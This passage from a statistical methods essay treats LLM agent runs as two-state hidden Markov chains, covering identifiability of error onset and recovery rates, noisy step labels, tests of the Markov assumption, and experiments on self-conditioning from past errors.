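| Failure after step 3 | *af*(2 − *a* − *s* − *b* − *f*) | 0.0096 | 0.0037 |

We can solve these from top to bottom. The first row gives *s*, the second then gives *a*, the third *f* and the fourth *b*. (If *f* is zero, successes after step 3 give *b* instead. If *a* is zero, the agent never makes an error and no data can show how it would recover.) All four rates are therefore identifiable without step labels.

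This proves identifiability, but using it to estimate the rates would give very imprecise results. In 300 runs of the invented agent, only about 12 succeed after step 1 and 11 after step 2, so the standard error of the onset rate would be about 0.38. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 400,000 runs. A likelihood that uses every ending time gives much more precise estimates. By step 10, for example, about 31 of the invented agent's runs have failed, compared with 18 for the agent that never recovers.

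### When runs can succeed with an error outstanding

The derivation depends on the two zeros in the invented agent's transition matrix, but the AppWorld results showed that at least one of those entries can be nonzero under a real success test. If a run can end in success or failure from either condition, there are six free probabilities: onset, recovery, and success and failure from each condition.

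The ending times determine at most five quantities. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the chance of success after step *t*. In any chain with two working states,

$$x_t=(\text{trace of }Q)\,x_{t-1}-(\text{determinant of }Q)\,x_{t-2},$$

where the trace of *Q* is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put. Failures follow the same recurrence. The first two values for success, the first two for failure, the trace and the determinant therefore fix the whole distribution. That makes six numbers, but all the chances must add up to 1, which leaves five.

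The missing quantity matters in practice. Each row below describes an agent that succeeds with probability 0.04 per on-track step and never fails from on track. All four agents have exactly the same chance of success and of failure after every step:

| Onset rate | Recovery rate | Success per in-error step | Failure per in-error step | Passing runs that end in error | Success if the onset rate is halved |
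|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 20% | 78% |
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 40% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 80% | 71% |

To construct such agents, let *L* hold the probabilities of the two endings from each condition. The chances of ending after step *t* are (1, 0)*Q*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*L*. Now replace *Q* with *B*<sup>−1</sup>*QB* and *L* with *B*<sup>−1</sup>*L*, where

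$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-m&1+m\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the product, each *B* cancels the inverse next to it, and the one left at the front has no effect because (1, 0)*B* = (1, 0). The rows of the table use *m* = 0, 1, 2 and 4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives common agent metrics from the distribution of the number of steps to success, and these four agents would score the same on all of those metrics.

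In this example, the share of passing runs that end with an error outstanding (the fifth column) is enough to identify the right row, and an expert can estimate it with little effort by inspecting the finished work. Suppose the share is really 20% and the expert inspects 50 passing runs. Even if we knew the ending times perfectly, this would give the onset rate only to within about 0.03 of 0.12, but that is much narrower than the range from 0.06 to 0.31.

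### Labels of unknown accuracy

Step labels help even if nobody knows how accurate they are, though labels on isolated steps need several labellers to determine the error rate. Two independent labellers can produce four pairs of labels, which give three free proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of steps in error and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Three labellers give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) likewise requires at least three conditionally independent judgements to identify a yes-or-no state from repeated answers.

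In a trace, neighbouring steps can stand in for the missing labellers. Take three consecutive steps. If we knew the true state at the middle one, the three labels would be independent of each other, just like the labels of three people who read the same step. Allman and colleagues use this idea to prove a general result for chains with *r* hidden states and κ kinds of label. The distribution of 2*k* + 1 consecutive labels identifies the parameters, up to a renaming of the states, if

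$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r.$$

With two states and two labels, *k* = 1, so three consecutive labels are enough. A model with four states, such as one that separates visible from invisible errors and detours from ordinary work, needs seven consecutive labels if they are yes-or-no, but only three if there are four kinds of label. The result is *generic*, meaning it can fail for special parameter values, though these make up a set of zero volume. It also assumes that we know the number of states.

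We can check the two-state case by hand for an agent that never finishes, such as one that watches a server. Suppose its onset rate is 0.06 and its recovery rate is 0.20, as before, and the labeller again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Let *e* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) be the share of steps in error, ρ = 1 − *a* − *b*, and *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Score each flag as 1 and each unflagged step as 0, and subtract the average. Let *C*<sub>1</sub> be the average product of two neighbouring scores, *C*<sub>2</sub> of two scores that are two steps apart, and *C*<sub>3</sub> of three in a row. Then

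$$C_1=e(1-e)J^2\rho,\qquad C_2=e(1-e)J^2\rho^2,\qquad C_3=e(1-e)(1-2e)J^3\rho^2,$$

$$\text{so}\qquad\rho=\frac{C_2}{C_1},\qquad J^2=\Bigl(\frac{C_3}{C_2}\Bigr)^2+\frac{4C_1^2}{C_2}.$$

In this example, the three averages are 0.0739, 0.0547 and 0.0221, which give ρ = 0.74 and *J*<sup>2</sup> = 0.5625. The share of flagged steps, 22.3%, gives the fourth equation for the four unknowns. Neighbouring pairs give only this share and *C*<sub>1</sub>, so the earlier correction of pair counts needed the sensitivity and specificity from elsewhere.

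### Label swapping

The last formula gives *J*<sup>2</sup> and not *J*, so *J* could be 0.75 or −0.75. Each value leads to a complete set of parameters that fits the labels equally well:

| | *J* = 0.75 | *J* = −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset rate | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Recovery rate | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column describes the same process with the names of the two states exchanged, a problem called *label swapping*. Rosychuk and Thompson prove that, in the standard case, exactly two sets of parameters give the same distribution for a two-state chain in continuous time. They rule out the wrong set by requiring both error probabilities of the test to be below one half.

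For agents, it is safer to require only that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which is the condition in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. A cautious labeller may raise very few false alarms but miss most errors. Zhao and colleagues' monitor, for example, caught at most 29% of the partial traces that were past lock-in. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.29 and a specificity of 0.97 is informative, but the stricter rule would exclude both its true parameters and the swapped ones. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2023), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, also attribute the identifiability problem in regressions with a misclassified yes-or-no outcome to label swapping.

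The swap is not possible for ordinary agent runs because they start on track. Every flag at step 1 is therefore a false alarm, so the share of first steps that are flagged is 1 minus the specificity. Swapping the names would mean that every run started in error, which the model rules out.

### Conditions for finite runs

Allman and colleagues' theorem assumes that the chain has reached its long-run distribution. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) extends identification to other starting distributions, using 11 consecutive observations for two states. Agent runs also end, so they need a separate argument, which relies mostly on the matrix *B*. The probability of a labelled trace is a product of *Q*s with a diagonal label matrix *D* between them. If *Q* is replaced by *B*<sup>−1</sup>*QB*, keeping the product the same requires replacing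 each *D* with *B*<sup>−1</sup>*DB*. This matrix is diagonal only if *m* = 0 or if the labeller flags on-track and in-error steps equally often. Informative labels therefore rule out every row in the table of look-alike agents except *m* = 0.

A fuller version of this argument covers all the other candidate matrices. Together, noisy labels and ending times determine all six movement probabilities and the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, provided that three conditions hold:

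| Condition | Formula | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes errors | *a* > 0 | An agent that never errs |
| The labels carry information | Sensitivity + specificity ≠ 1 | Coin-flip labels |
| The present state affects the next one | det *Q* ≠ 0 | Two states with identical dynamics |

For an agent that never finishes, the last condition reduces to *a* + *b* ≠ 1. If *a* + *b* = 1, a run in error is as likely to be on track at the next step as a run that is on track now, so neighbouring labels contain no information about each other. The invented agent, with det *Q* = 0.618, is far from this limit. But the result also requires the labeller's mistakes to be independent from step to step, so it doesn't apply to a labeller who misses whole error spells.

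Being close to one of these limits is almost as bad as being on it. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, calculated how much data a two-state chain needs as it approaches them. Let δ be a lower bound on both rates, ε a lower bound on |1 − *a* − *b*|, and ζ a lower bound on the distance between the two label distributions, which is √2 × |*J*| for yes-or-no labels. In the worst case, estimating the rates to within *E* takes a number of steps proportional to

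$$\frac{\max(\delta^2,\ \varepsilon^2\zeta^2)}{E^2\,\delta^2\,\varepsilon^4\,\zeta^6}.$$

For an agent that rarely errs and a reasonably good labeller, εζ is larger than δ and the expression simplifies to 1/(*E*<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>ε<sup>2</sup>ζ<sup>4</sup>). Halving *J*, for example from a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 to 0.40 and 0.975, multiplies the required steps by 16. Halving the onset rate multiplies the required steps by four for the same absolute precision, and by 16 for the same precision relative to the rate. These are worst-case results for one long sequence, so they are a better guide to how fast the difficulty grows than to how large a particular study should be.

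### Four checks on a fitted model

The formulas above cover two conditions. With more states, there may be no easy way to know whether a model is identifiable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a given hidden Markov model with finitely many states and labels is identifiable. They also prove that several versions of the problem are coNP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, analysts rely on numerical checks.

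**Several starting points.** Running the fitting algorithm from several guesses guards against local maxima. It can also reveal rates that aren't identifiable: if two starts reach the same likelihood with different rates, the data can't determine which are right. Rosychuk and Islam (2009), in *Parameter estimation in a model for misclassified Markov data*, examine starting from the transition estimates that would be right if the labels were perfect, and starting from a guess at the labeller's accuracy. Both are worth trying, along with some random starts. Erratic results may occur because the parameters are close to values at which they can't be learned. Abraham and colleagues give this as the main reason for the bad behaviour of EM reported in an earlier study.

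**Profile likelihood.** A profile for the recovery rate plots the best likelihood at each of a series of fixed values of the rate, with all the other parameters refitted each time. A 95% interval contains the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If we know only the ending times and allow success and failure from both conditions, the invented agent's expected profile is exactly flat from 0 to 0.20. A standard error calculated at a single point would not reveal this. *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring* (2023) found flat profiles, some with several peaks, in survival models that were nearly equivalent to simpler ones.

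**Rank of the information matrix.** The information matrix measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the likelihood falls, so if the rank is below the number of parameters, some combination of them can change without lowering the likelihood. We can often find this rank without any data. Zubia and Jansen describe a method by the statistician Diana Cole that starts from an *exhaustive summary*, a list of expressions that fully describe the distribution of the data. The method differentiates each expression with respect to each parameter. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of parameters and combinations of parameters that can be estimated, as *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (2019) explains.

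The four early endings of a run are enough to show this for the four-rate model. With the endings as rows, in the order of the table, and *s*, *a*, *f* and *b* as columns, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ *&-s&0&0\\ 0&f&a&0\\ *&*&*&-af\end{pmatrix},$$

where the asterisks don't affect the determinant. The determinant is *sa*<sup>2</sup>*f*, so the rank is four whenever all three of these probabilities are positive. The six-probability model has a rank of at most five.

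On real data, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is rarely exactly zero because of rounding and chance. The *Hessian method* in the 2023 study of hazard models divides it by the largest eigenvalue, and a ratio near zero warns that the data may not determine the rates. The ratio depends on the units, so it makes sense to put all the probabilities on the same scale first, such as log-odds. This check is only *local*, meaning that it can find a flat direction around one solution but not a separate solution elsewhere, such as one created by swapping labels.

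An analyst can check the estimates by simulating a few hundred batches from the fitted chain, with the same number of runs, the same step caps and the same rate of label mistakes as the real data, and fitting the model to each batch. If the resulting estimates scatter widely or fall far from the rates used in the simulation, the estimates from the real data are unreliable too. The fits should not all start from the rates used in the simulation, because an optimiser tends to stay near its starting point when the likelihood is flat, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they are.

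Rosychuk and Thompson ran this kind of simulation for weekly tests for a parasite. When visits to a state were shorter than the week between tests, estimates varied a lot from one simulated data set to the next. About three tests per visit to each state were enough to estimate the rates and small error probabilities in the settings they tried. The invented agent's errors last 3.3 steps on average, so labelling every step barely meets this rule of thumb. Labelling every third step to save money would fall well short of it.

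They also simulated patients who broke the model's assumptions. Rates varied from patient to patient, and the time spent in a state did not follow the Markov pattern. The fitted model estimated that both states lasted longer than many patients had been observed, and the likelihood was almost flat in one direction. An implausible estimate like this can therefore be a sign of a wrong model or of too little data.

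### Which extra data help most

It is sometimes possible to manage without any extra data. Benoit, Chan and colleagues estimated misclassification in a three-state model of Alzheimer's disease without a gold standard, meaning a measurement treated as the truth. But their results, like all those above, depend on the model's assumptions about mistakes. More informative data allow weaker assumptions:

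| Extra data | What they add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-labelled runs | Sensitivity, specificity, and whether mistakes persist | Errors the expert can't see |
| Checkpoint tests | The true state at chosen steps | Errors outside the tests, and changes between checks |
| A second independent labeller | More information at every step | Errors both labellers miss |
| Injected errors | Sensitivity and recovery for known errors | The natural onset rate, and specificity |

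Gold labels come first because they replace assumptions with measurements. If they cover complete runs, they show the true transitions and whether a labeller misses errors at random or for whole spells. Even if they establish only the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, the problem becomes much easier, because only the transition rates remain to be estimated. *Bias correction of two‐state latent Markov process parameter estimates under misclassification* (2003), by Rosychuk and Thompson, examines this case.

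Even an expert can miss errors by reading only the trace. In some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trace contained no evidence against the main error, so having more people read it may not expose the error. A checkpoint test on a saved copy of the work might, which is a good reason to rank tests above a second labeller. But Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's local state doesn't undo its effects on outside services, so a saved copy can look correct even though the agent has already sent the wrong email.

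A second labeller is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Asking the same language model twice doesn't achieve this. With two labellers on every step, we can also test the assumption that a labeller's mistakes are independent from step to step. If, among the steps that labeller A flags, labeller B misses errors mostly in long blocks, then B's mistakes persist and the ordinary hidden Markov model will give misleading rates.

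Injected errors are last because they say least about the agent's natural errors, but they can separate the two agents with equal pass rates using only pass/fail results. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the success rate of ordinary runs and *P*<sub>1</sub> that of runs that start with an injected error. If a run must be on track to succeed,

$$\frac{b}{b+f}=\frac{P_1}{P_0},\qquad\frac{a}{s}=\frac{1-P_0}{P_0-P_1}.$$

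The invented agent succeeds in 4/9 of the runs with an injected error, so it recovers from two thirds of its errors and has 1.5 onsets per completion. The agent that never recovers fails all of those runs, so it recovers from none of its errors and has 0.5 onsets per completion. These figures are still ratios, not rates per step, and they assume that injected errors are as hard to repair as natural ones. Restarting from an agent's own failed runs, as Hu and colleagues did, provides realistic errors, but only ones that the agent has already failed to repair.

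### What a prior can do

A Bayesian analysis always produces a posterior distribution, even if the rates aren't identifiable. The data narrow only the combinations of the rates that they determine, and the rest depends on the prior. Suppose we know the invented agent's ending times, allow success with an error outstanding, and put a uniform prior from 0 to 10% on the share of passing runs that end in error. The onset rate then lies between 0.06 and 0.09, and the recovery rate between 0.19 and 0.20. If the prior extends to 40% instead, the onset rate lies between 0.06 and 0.18, and the recovery rate between 0.12 and 0.20. More runs would not narrow any of these ranges.

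Such a prior is useful if it comes from evidence, for example an inspection of passing runs. If somebody chose it for convenience, the narrow posterior is misleading. Wang, Wang and Swartz find in *Inference for Misclassified Multinomial Data with Covariates* that the prior has an important effect on the results of their Bayesian model, which can include a subset of data with error-free labels. The simplest precaution is to plot the prior and posterior for each rate together, then repeat the analysis with a different reasonable prior. If a posterior looks like its prior and changes when the prior changes, the data contain little information about that rate.

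A prior solves label swapping if it excludes one of the two versions. With a prior that treats both versions alike, the posterior for the agent that watches a server has two equal peaks, and its average onset and recovery rates are both about 0.13, which matches neither version. Requiring sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1 removes the wrong peak but has no effect on a flat direction within the correct version.

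## Testing whether earlier errors change the rates

The estimates and identifiability results so far assume that rates are constant and don't depend on earlier errors. That is a strong assumption for an agent that rereads its own mistakes at every step. In *self-conditioning*, the errors in an agent's context make further errors more likely. But errors also cluster when some tasks are harder than others. The difference matters because clearing the context might help a self-conditioning agent but wouldn't make a hard task easier.

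### Four departures from constant rates

| Departure | What changes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The rates change with the step number | Step number in a regression |
| Duration dependence | The recovery rate changes with the time already spent in error | Duration terms, or a semi-Markov model |
| Dependence on past errors | The rates change with the number of earlier errors | Past-error terms in a regression |
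| Heterogeneity | The rates differ between tasks or runs | Task effects, or a test for hidden differences |

Drift alone doesn't violate the Markov assumption in its usual statistical sense. Titman and Putter (2022), in *General tests of the Markov property in multi-state models*, let the rates depend on the current state, the time and any recorded covariates, but on nothing else in the history. An agent that gets steadily worse after step 20, whatever happened before, fits that definition, though not the constant rates assumed in the invented example.

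When tasks differ in difficulty, pooled runs will still violate the Markov assumption even if each task follows its own Markov chain, because a run's past errors are evidence of how hard its task is.

### Comparing first-order and second-order chains

The simplest test checks whether a second-order chain, which also uses the previous state, predicts the next state better than a first-order one. Anderson and Goodman published the classical version in 1957. Let *n<sub>hij</sub>* be the number of times a run was in state *h*, then *i*, then *j*, with a dot for any position we add up over. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

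$$G=2\sum_{h,i,j}n_{hij}\,\ln\frac{n_{hij}/n_{hi\cdot}}{n_{\cdot ij}/n_{\cdot i\cdot}}.$$

If the chain is first-order, *G* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra free probabilities in the second-order chain. The invented agent has three possible next states from either condition, so each row has two free probabilities. Splitting both rows by the previous state adds four more. With four degrees of freedom, the test rejects the first-order chain at the 5% level if *G* is above 9.49.

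The degrees of freedom a program uses are worth checking. *Cronos*, a pipeline for studying microbial communities over time, applies a closely related test to the same triples. For two states with every triple present, its formula gives five degrees of freedom, although the second-order chain has only two more free probabilities than the first-order one. Using five instead of two would make real departures from a first-order chain harder to detect.

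The test is poor at detecting long memory because it adds only one step of history. Suppose a self-conditioning version of the invented agent has an onset rate of 0.06 until its first error and 0.12 afterward. In 300 runs, the order test would compare about 240 on-track steps that directly follow an error with about 3,960 that follow another on-track step. Their onset rates would be 0.12 and 0.08, a difference of only about two standard errors, because the second group also includes many steps from runs with past errors. Comparing all steps before the first error with all on-track steps after it gives 0.06 and 0.12, a difference of more than six standard errors. TraceToChain's order comparison rejected every simulated second-order chain, but those chains were easier to detect because their memory was exactly one step longer.

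### A regression with one row per step

A regression can use as much of the history as we choose to describe. Each on-track step becomes a row that records whether an onset followed, and each step in error becomes a row that records whether a recovery followed. A logistic regression then models the log-odds of each event:

$$\text{log-odds of onset}=\alpha+\beta_1t+\beta_2k+u_{\text{task}},$$

$$\text{log-odds of recovery}=\alpha'+\gamma_1t+\gamma_2d+\gamma_3k+v_{\text{task}}.$$

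Here *t* is the step number, *k* is the number of earlier errors, *d* is the number of steps spent so far in the current error, and *u* and *v* are task effects. Each departure has its own term. For example, a β<sub>2</sub> of 0.69 means that each past error doubles the odds of another. Each term can be tested by setting it to zero, refitting the model, and using twice the drop in log-likelihood as the test statistic. The chances of success and failure need similar regressions, or a single multinomial regression that models all the outcomes of a step together.

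The invented agent's 300 runs contain 180 onsets in 3,000 on-track steps before the first error and 120 in 2,000 afterwards, so both rates are 0.06. With this much data, a simple comparison of the two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to a little over 0.08 after the first error. It could easily miss a smaller effect, so a non-significant result wouldn't rule one out.

Medical studies usually include the time a patient entered the current state as a variable in a Cox regression, which leaves the effect of calendar or study time unspecified. Titman and Putter explain that this amounts to a test for duration dependence, because the entry time is the current time minus the time spent in the state, and the model already accounts for the current time. Similarly, a regression can't include linear effects of the step number, the entry step and the duration together, because any two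 of them determine the third.

*Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* is a worked example of such a test. A covariate for patients' history suggested that the Markov assumption was unreasonable, and the paper used a semi-Markov model instead. The weakness of the test is that it depends on choosing the right summary of the past. Titman and Putter mention the number of previous visits to a state as another option, but warn that choosing well may take substantive knowledge of the process. For agents, the number of past errors still visible in the context may be a better choice than the total number, especially if the scaffold summarises old steps.

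### Grouping runs by where they were earlier

Titman and Putter developed a more general test that doesn't require choosing a summary. If the process is Markov, runs that are on track at step 15 should have the same chance of later errors whether they were on track or in error at step 10. Suppose 100 runs are on track at step 15, and 20 of them were in error at step 10. If 10 of the 100 fall into error at the next step, about two of those should come from the group of 20. The test adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers over all later steps and divides the total by its standard error. This is the *log-rank test*, which researchers use in medical trials to compare survival between two treatments.

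The result of a single comparison depends on the choice of step 10, so Titman and Putter repeat the comparison over a range of earlier steps and take the largest or the average absolute value of the test statistic. Because the comparisons overlap, an ordinary p-value would be wrong, so they find the correct reference distribution with a *wild bootstrap*. This repeatedly multiplies each observed move's contribution by a new random number with mean 0 and variance 1 and recalculates the statistic. The range should leave out the first steps, when almost every agent run is still on track, and the last ones, when few runs remain.

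Titman and Putter also consider an existing test for *frailty*, an unrecorded multiplier that raises or lowers all of a subject's rates together. The test checks whether the variance of this multiplier is zero. A hard task probably raises an agent's onset rate and lowers its recovery rate, so one multiplier would describe both rates poorly. Titman and Putter raise the same objection for patients and suggest applying the test only to a set of moves that the multiplier should affect in the same way. An agent study could apply it to onsets alone.

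No test performed best in every setting in their simulations. The regression on entry time had good power in a wide range of settings, while the log-rank tests were most useful when the memory faded or varied over time. The R package mstate includes the log-rank version as Titman and Putter's *MarkovTest*, and another package, *markovMSM*, includes several kinds of test. *Analysis of Complex Survival Data* (2022) describes another test, which measures the area between the curves from two estimators, only one of which assumes the Markov property.

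These tests can all reject the Markov assumption without showing why it fails. A log-rank test, for example, will reject it if the tasks differ enough, even if no error affects a later one. Titman and Putter describe a version of this test for processes that are Markov given the covariates, so the covariates should include the task, or at least its difficulty.

### Hard tasks can look like self-conditioning

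Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an onset rate of 0.02 and half have 0.10, and both halves contribute the same number of on-track steps. Nothing the agent does affects its later errors. Each on-track step is an opportunity for an onset, so we can compare opportunities that come after an onset with those that don't:

$$\text{after an onset: }\frac{0.02^2+0.10^2}{0.02+0.10}=8.7\%,$$

$$\text{otherwise: }\frac{0.02\times0.98+0.10\times0.90}{0.98+0.90}=5.8\%.$$

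Opportunities that follow an error come from hard tasks more often than other opportunities do. This difference alone makes the agent seem 50% more likely to make an error if it made one at the previous opportunity.

The pattern grows with the number of past errors. With equally many runs of each kind of task and the invented agent's other rates, the pooled onset rates are:

| Earlier errors in the run | Onset rate |
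|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 8.5% |

A plot of these figures would look like a clear case of self-conditioning. In 300 runs, the onset rates at steps with no past error and steps with at least one would differ by about three standard errors. Yet in the same runs, the onset rate would fall from 6.0% at step 1 to 5.0% at step 20, because runs of the hard tasks spend more of their time in error and end sooner.

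Differences among errors have a similar effect on recovery. Suppose half of all errors have a 30% chance of recovery per step, the other half have a 10% chance, and both have a 10% chance of failure per step. The pooled recovery rate is then 20% at the first step of a spell, 15% at the fifth and 11% at the tenth. It falls because the easier errors tend to be repaired sooner, even though no individual error becomes harder to repair.

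Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, may have run into this problem with real data. Yang models a task as a series of tool calls, each with the same chance of error on the first attempt and a higher chance on any retry whose context still contains a failed attempt. The evidence comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on one attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and, assuming eight calls per task, calculates that the error rate per call rose from 0.034 to 0.239, about sevenfold.

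The model's close fit doesn't support this explanation, because Yang chose the one unknown, the success rate of a retry, to match the one remaining number. A model with no contamination fits just as well. If the agent solves 81.2% of the tasks with probability 0.937 per attempt and can never solve the others, independent attempts produce the same two pass rates. It's also unclear whether the attempts shared a context, since the description Yang quotes is only "three consecutive attempts on the same issue".

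Yang's own comparison makes task difficulty a more plausible explanation for Verdent's gap. USEagent, another coding agent, started each retry afresh, so failed attempts could not have contaminated later ones. It solved 33.2% of tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. That gap is about twice as large as Verdent's, and Yang attributes it to differences in difficulty between tasks. Such differences could also account for some or all of Verdent's gap.

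A similar caution applies to the error rates in chains of reasoning that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They tested twelve models on tasks that require exact bookkeeping, such as rearranging a list through a series of swaps. They found an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step (95% interval 0.028 to 0.034) and 0.089 after an error (0.082 to 0.096), a ratio of 2.87. They describe this as errors spreading forward.

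These figures, like the similar contrast that Rahman and colleagues found, are compatible with a first-order chain, but they don't establish that one error causes the next. Errors that were independent within each trace would give the same 0.031 and 0.089 if four fifths of the steps came from traces with an error rate of 1.1% and one fifth from traces with a rate of 11.9%. Differences of that size would not be surprising. On the deeper list puzzles, for example, the models' accuracy without tools ranged from 17% to 42%.

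Guo and colleagues have better evidence for drift. In their model, the error rate per step starts at 0.02 for GPT-4o and rises by 0.001 with each step. A likelihood-ratio test on 5,000 puzzles rejected a constant error rate (p < 0.01) because accuracy fell faster and faster as the puzzles got longer. Simple heterogeneity would instead slow the decline, because the hard cases fail first. But the test compares puzzles of different lengths, not early and late steps of the same puzzle, and the steps of long puzzles may be harder from the start.

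### Wrong labels can look like memory

The second false alarm needs no differences between tasks. Return to the original invented agent and its labeller, who has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true chain is first-order, so an order test on the true states would reject it only 5% of the time. The labels give a different picture:

| Last two labels | Number | Next step is flagged | Flag rate |
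|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then unflagged | 481 | 100 | 0.21 |
| Unflagged, then unflagged | 4,184 | 430 | 0.10 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic for this comparison is about 40, well above the 3.84 needed to reject a first-order chain. This happens because an unflagged step right after a flag is often a missed error in the middle of a spell, and the agent is still in error at the next step. An analyst who treated the labels as true states would wrongly conclude that the agent is twice as likely to relapse soon after a recovery.

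So we can't learn much about an agent from an order test on raw labels. The test has to compare the labels with the predictions of a fitted hidden Markov model. In this example, the hidden chain with the correct rates predicts 100 and 430 flags in the two rows, which match the expected counts, while a first-order chain fitted to the labels predicts 55 and 475.

*A general goodness-of-fit test for Markov and hidden Markov models* (Titman and Sharples, 2008) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. An earlier test by Aguirre-Hernández and Farewell grouped observations with similar time gaps and covariates and compared the observed and expected numbers in each state, but it didn't work for processes with an absorbing state such as death. Titman and Sharples removed that restriction and allowed for misclassified states. Both changes matter for agent runs, because runs end in success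 or failure and their labels contain mistakes.

To apply the idea to a trace, we can use the forward recursion to calculate the probability that each step will be flagged, given the labels before it. We then group the steps by something that might reveal a departure from the model, such as the step number, the number of earlier flags or the task. For each group, we compare the number of flags, *O*, with the sum of the probabilities, *E*, and we add up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* across the groups. If steps with many earlier flags are flagged much more often than predicted but the other groups fit, the number of past errors probably matters, or the labeller's mistakes persist in a way that the model leaves out.

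The usual chi-squared table may give the wrong p-value for such a statistic, because chi-squared is a good approximation only in some cases. Titman's *Computation of the asymptotic null distribution of goodness-of-fit tests for multi-state models* examines how to calculate the correct distribution. It is easier to simulate a few hundred batches of runs from the fitted chain, refit the model to each, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the one from the real runs.

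When a model fits poorly, analysts are often tempted to add hidden states until it fits better. *Are Information Criteria Good Enough* (Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub, 2023) proposes choosing the number of states with a goodness-of-fit test instead of relying only on scores such as the AIC. With either method, an extra state may represent hard tasks, long errors, past errors or a labeller's blind spot, so we have to check which runs enter it, and when, before naming it.

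### Experiments that edit the agent's history

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by changing what is in the agent's context while keeping the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time.

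Accuracy nevertheless fell as the turns went on. It could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because the model was reacting to its own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that carrying an old mistake forward wouldn't by itself make later answers count as errors.

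With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Length affected larger models less, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, including for these large models. Since the task, the turn and the number of past answers were the same, the errors must have caused this further drop.

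For Qwen3 models with *thinking* enabled, which reason at length before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every past answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training with reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, and the scaffold removes old reasoning from the context, so the model works out each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect of earlier errors, and asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything in the older turns.

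The experiment shows that self-conditioning exists in some models, but not how common it is in agents. The model gets no feedback on its running total, whereas a coding agent sees failing tests. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a mistake. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because all the runs had failed and an agent facing a task it can't do will also repeat its mistakes.

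Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied repeated mistakes in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item stops a run just before a tool call that is bound to fail. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call at this point, and again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it wrote exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the error and in none before it.

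When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call, 83% of the effect remained. Most of the harm therefore came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it. Recording the failure of a *different* call instead removed most of the effect, so the models weren't simply reacting to any failure. A second identical failure made another repetition even more likely. In the two-condition model, this means that the recovery rate falls as the time spent in error increases.

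Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with different treatments of failed calls:

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it with its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep it and tell the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replace it with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keep it but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
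| Delete it | 80% | 33% |

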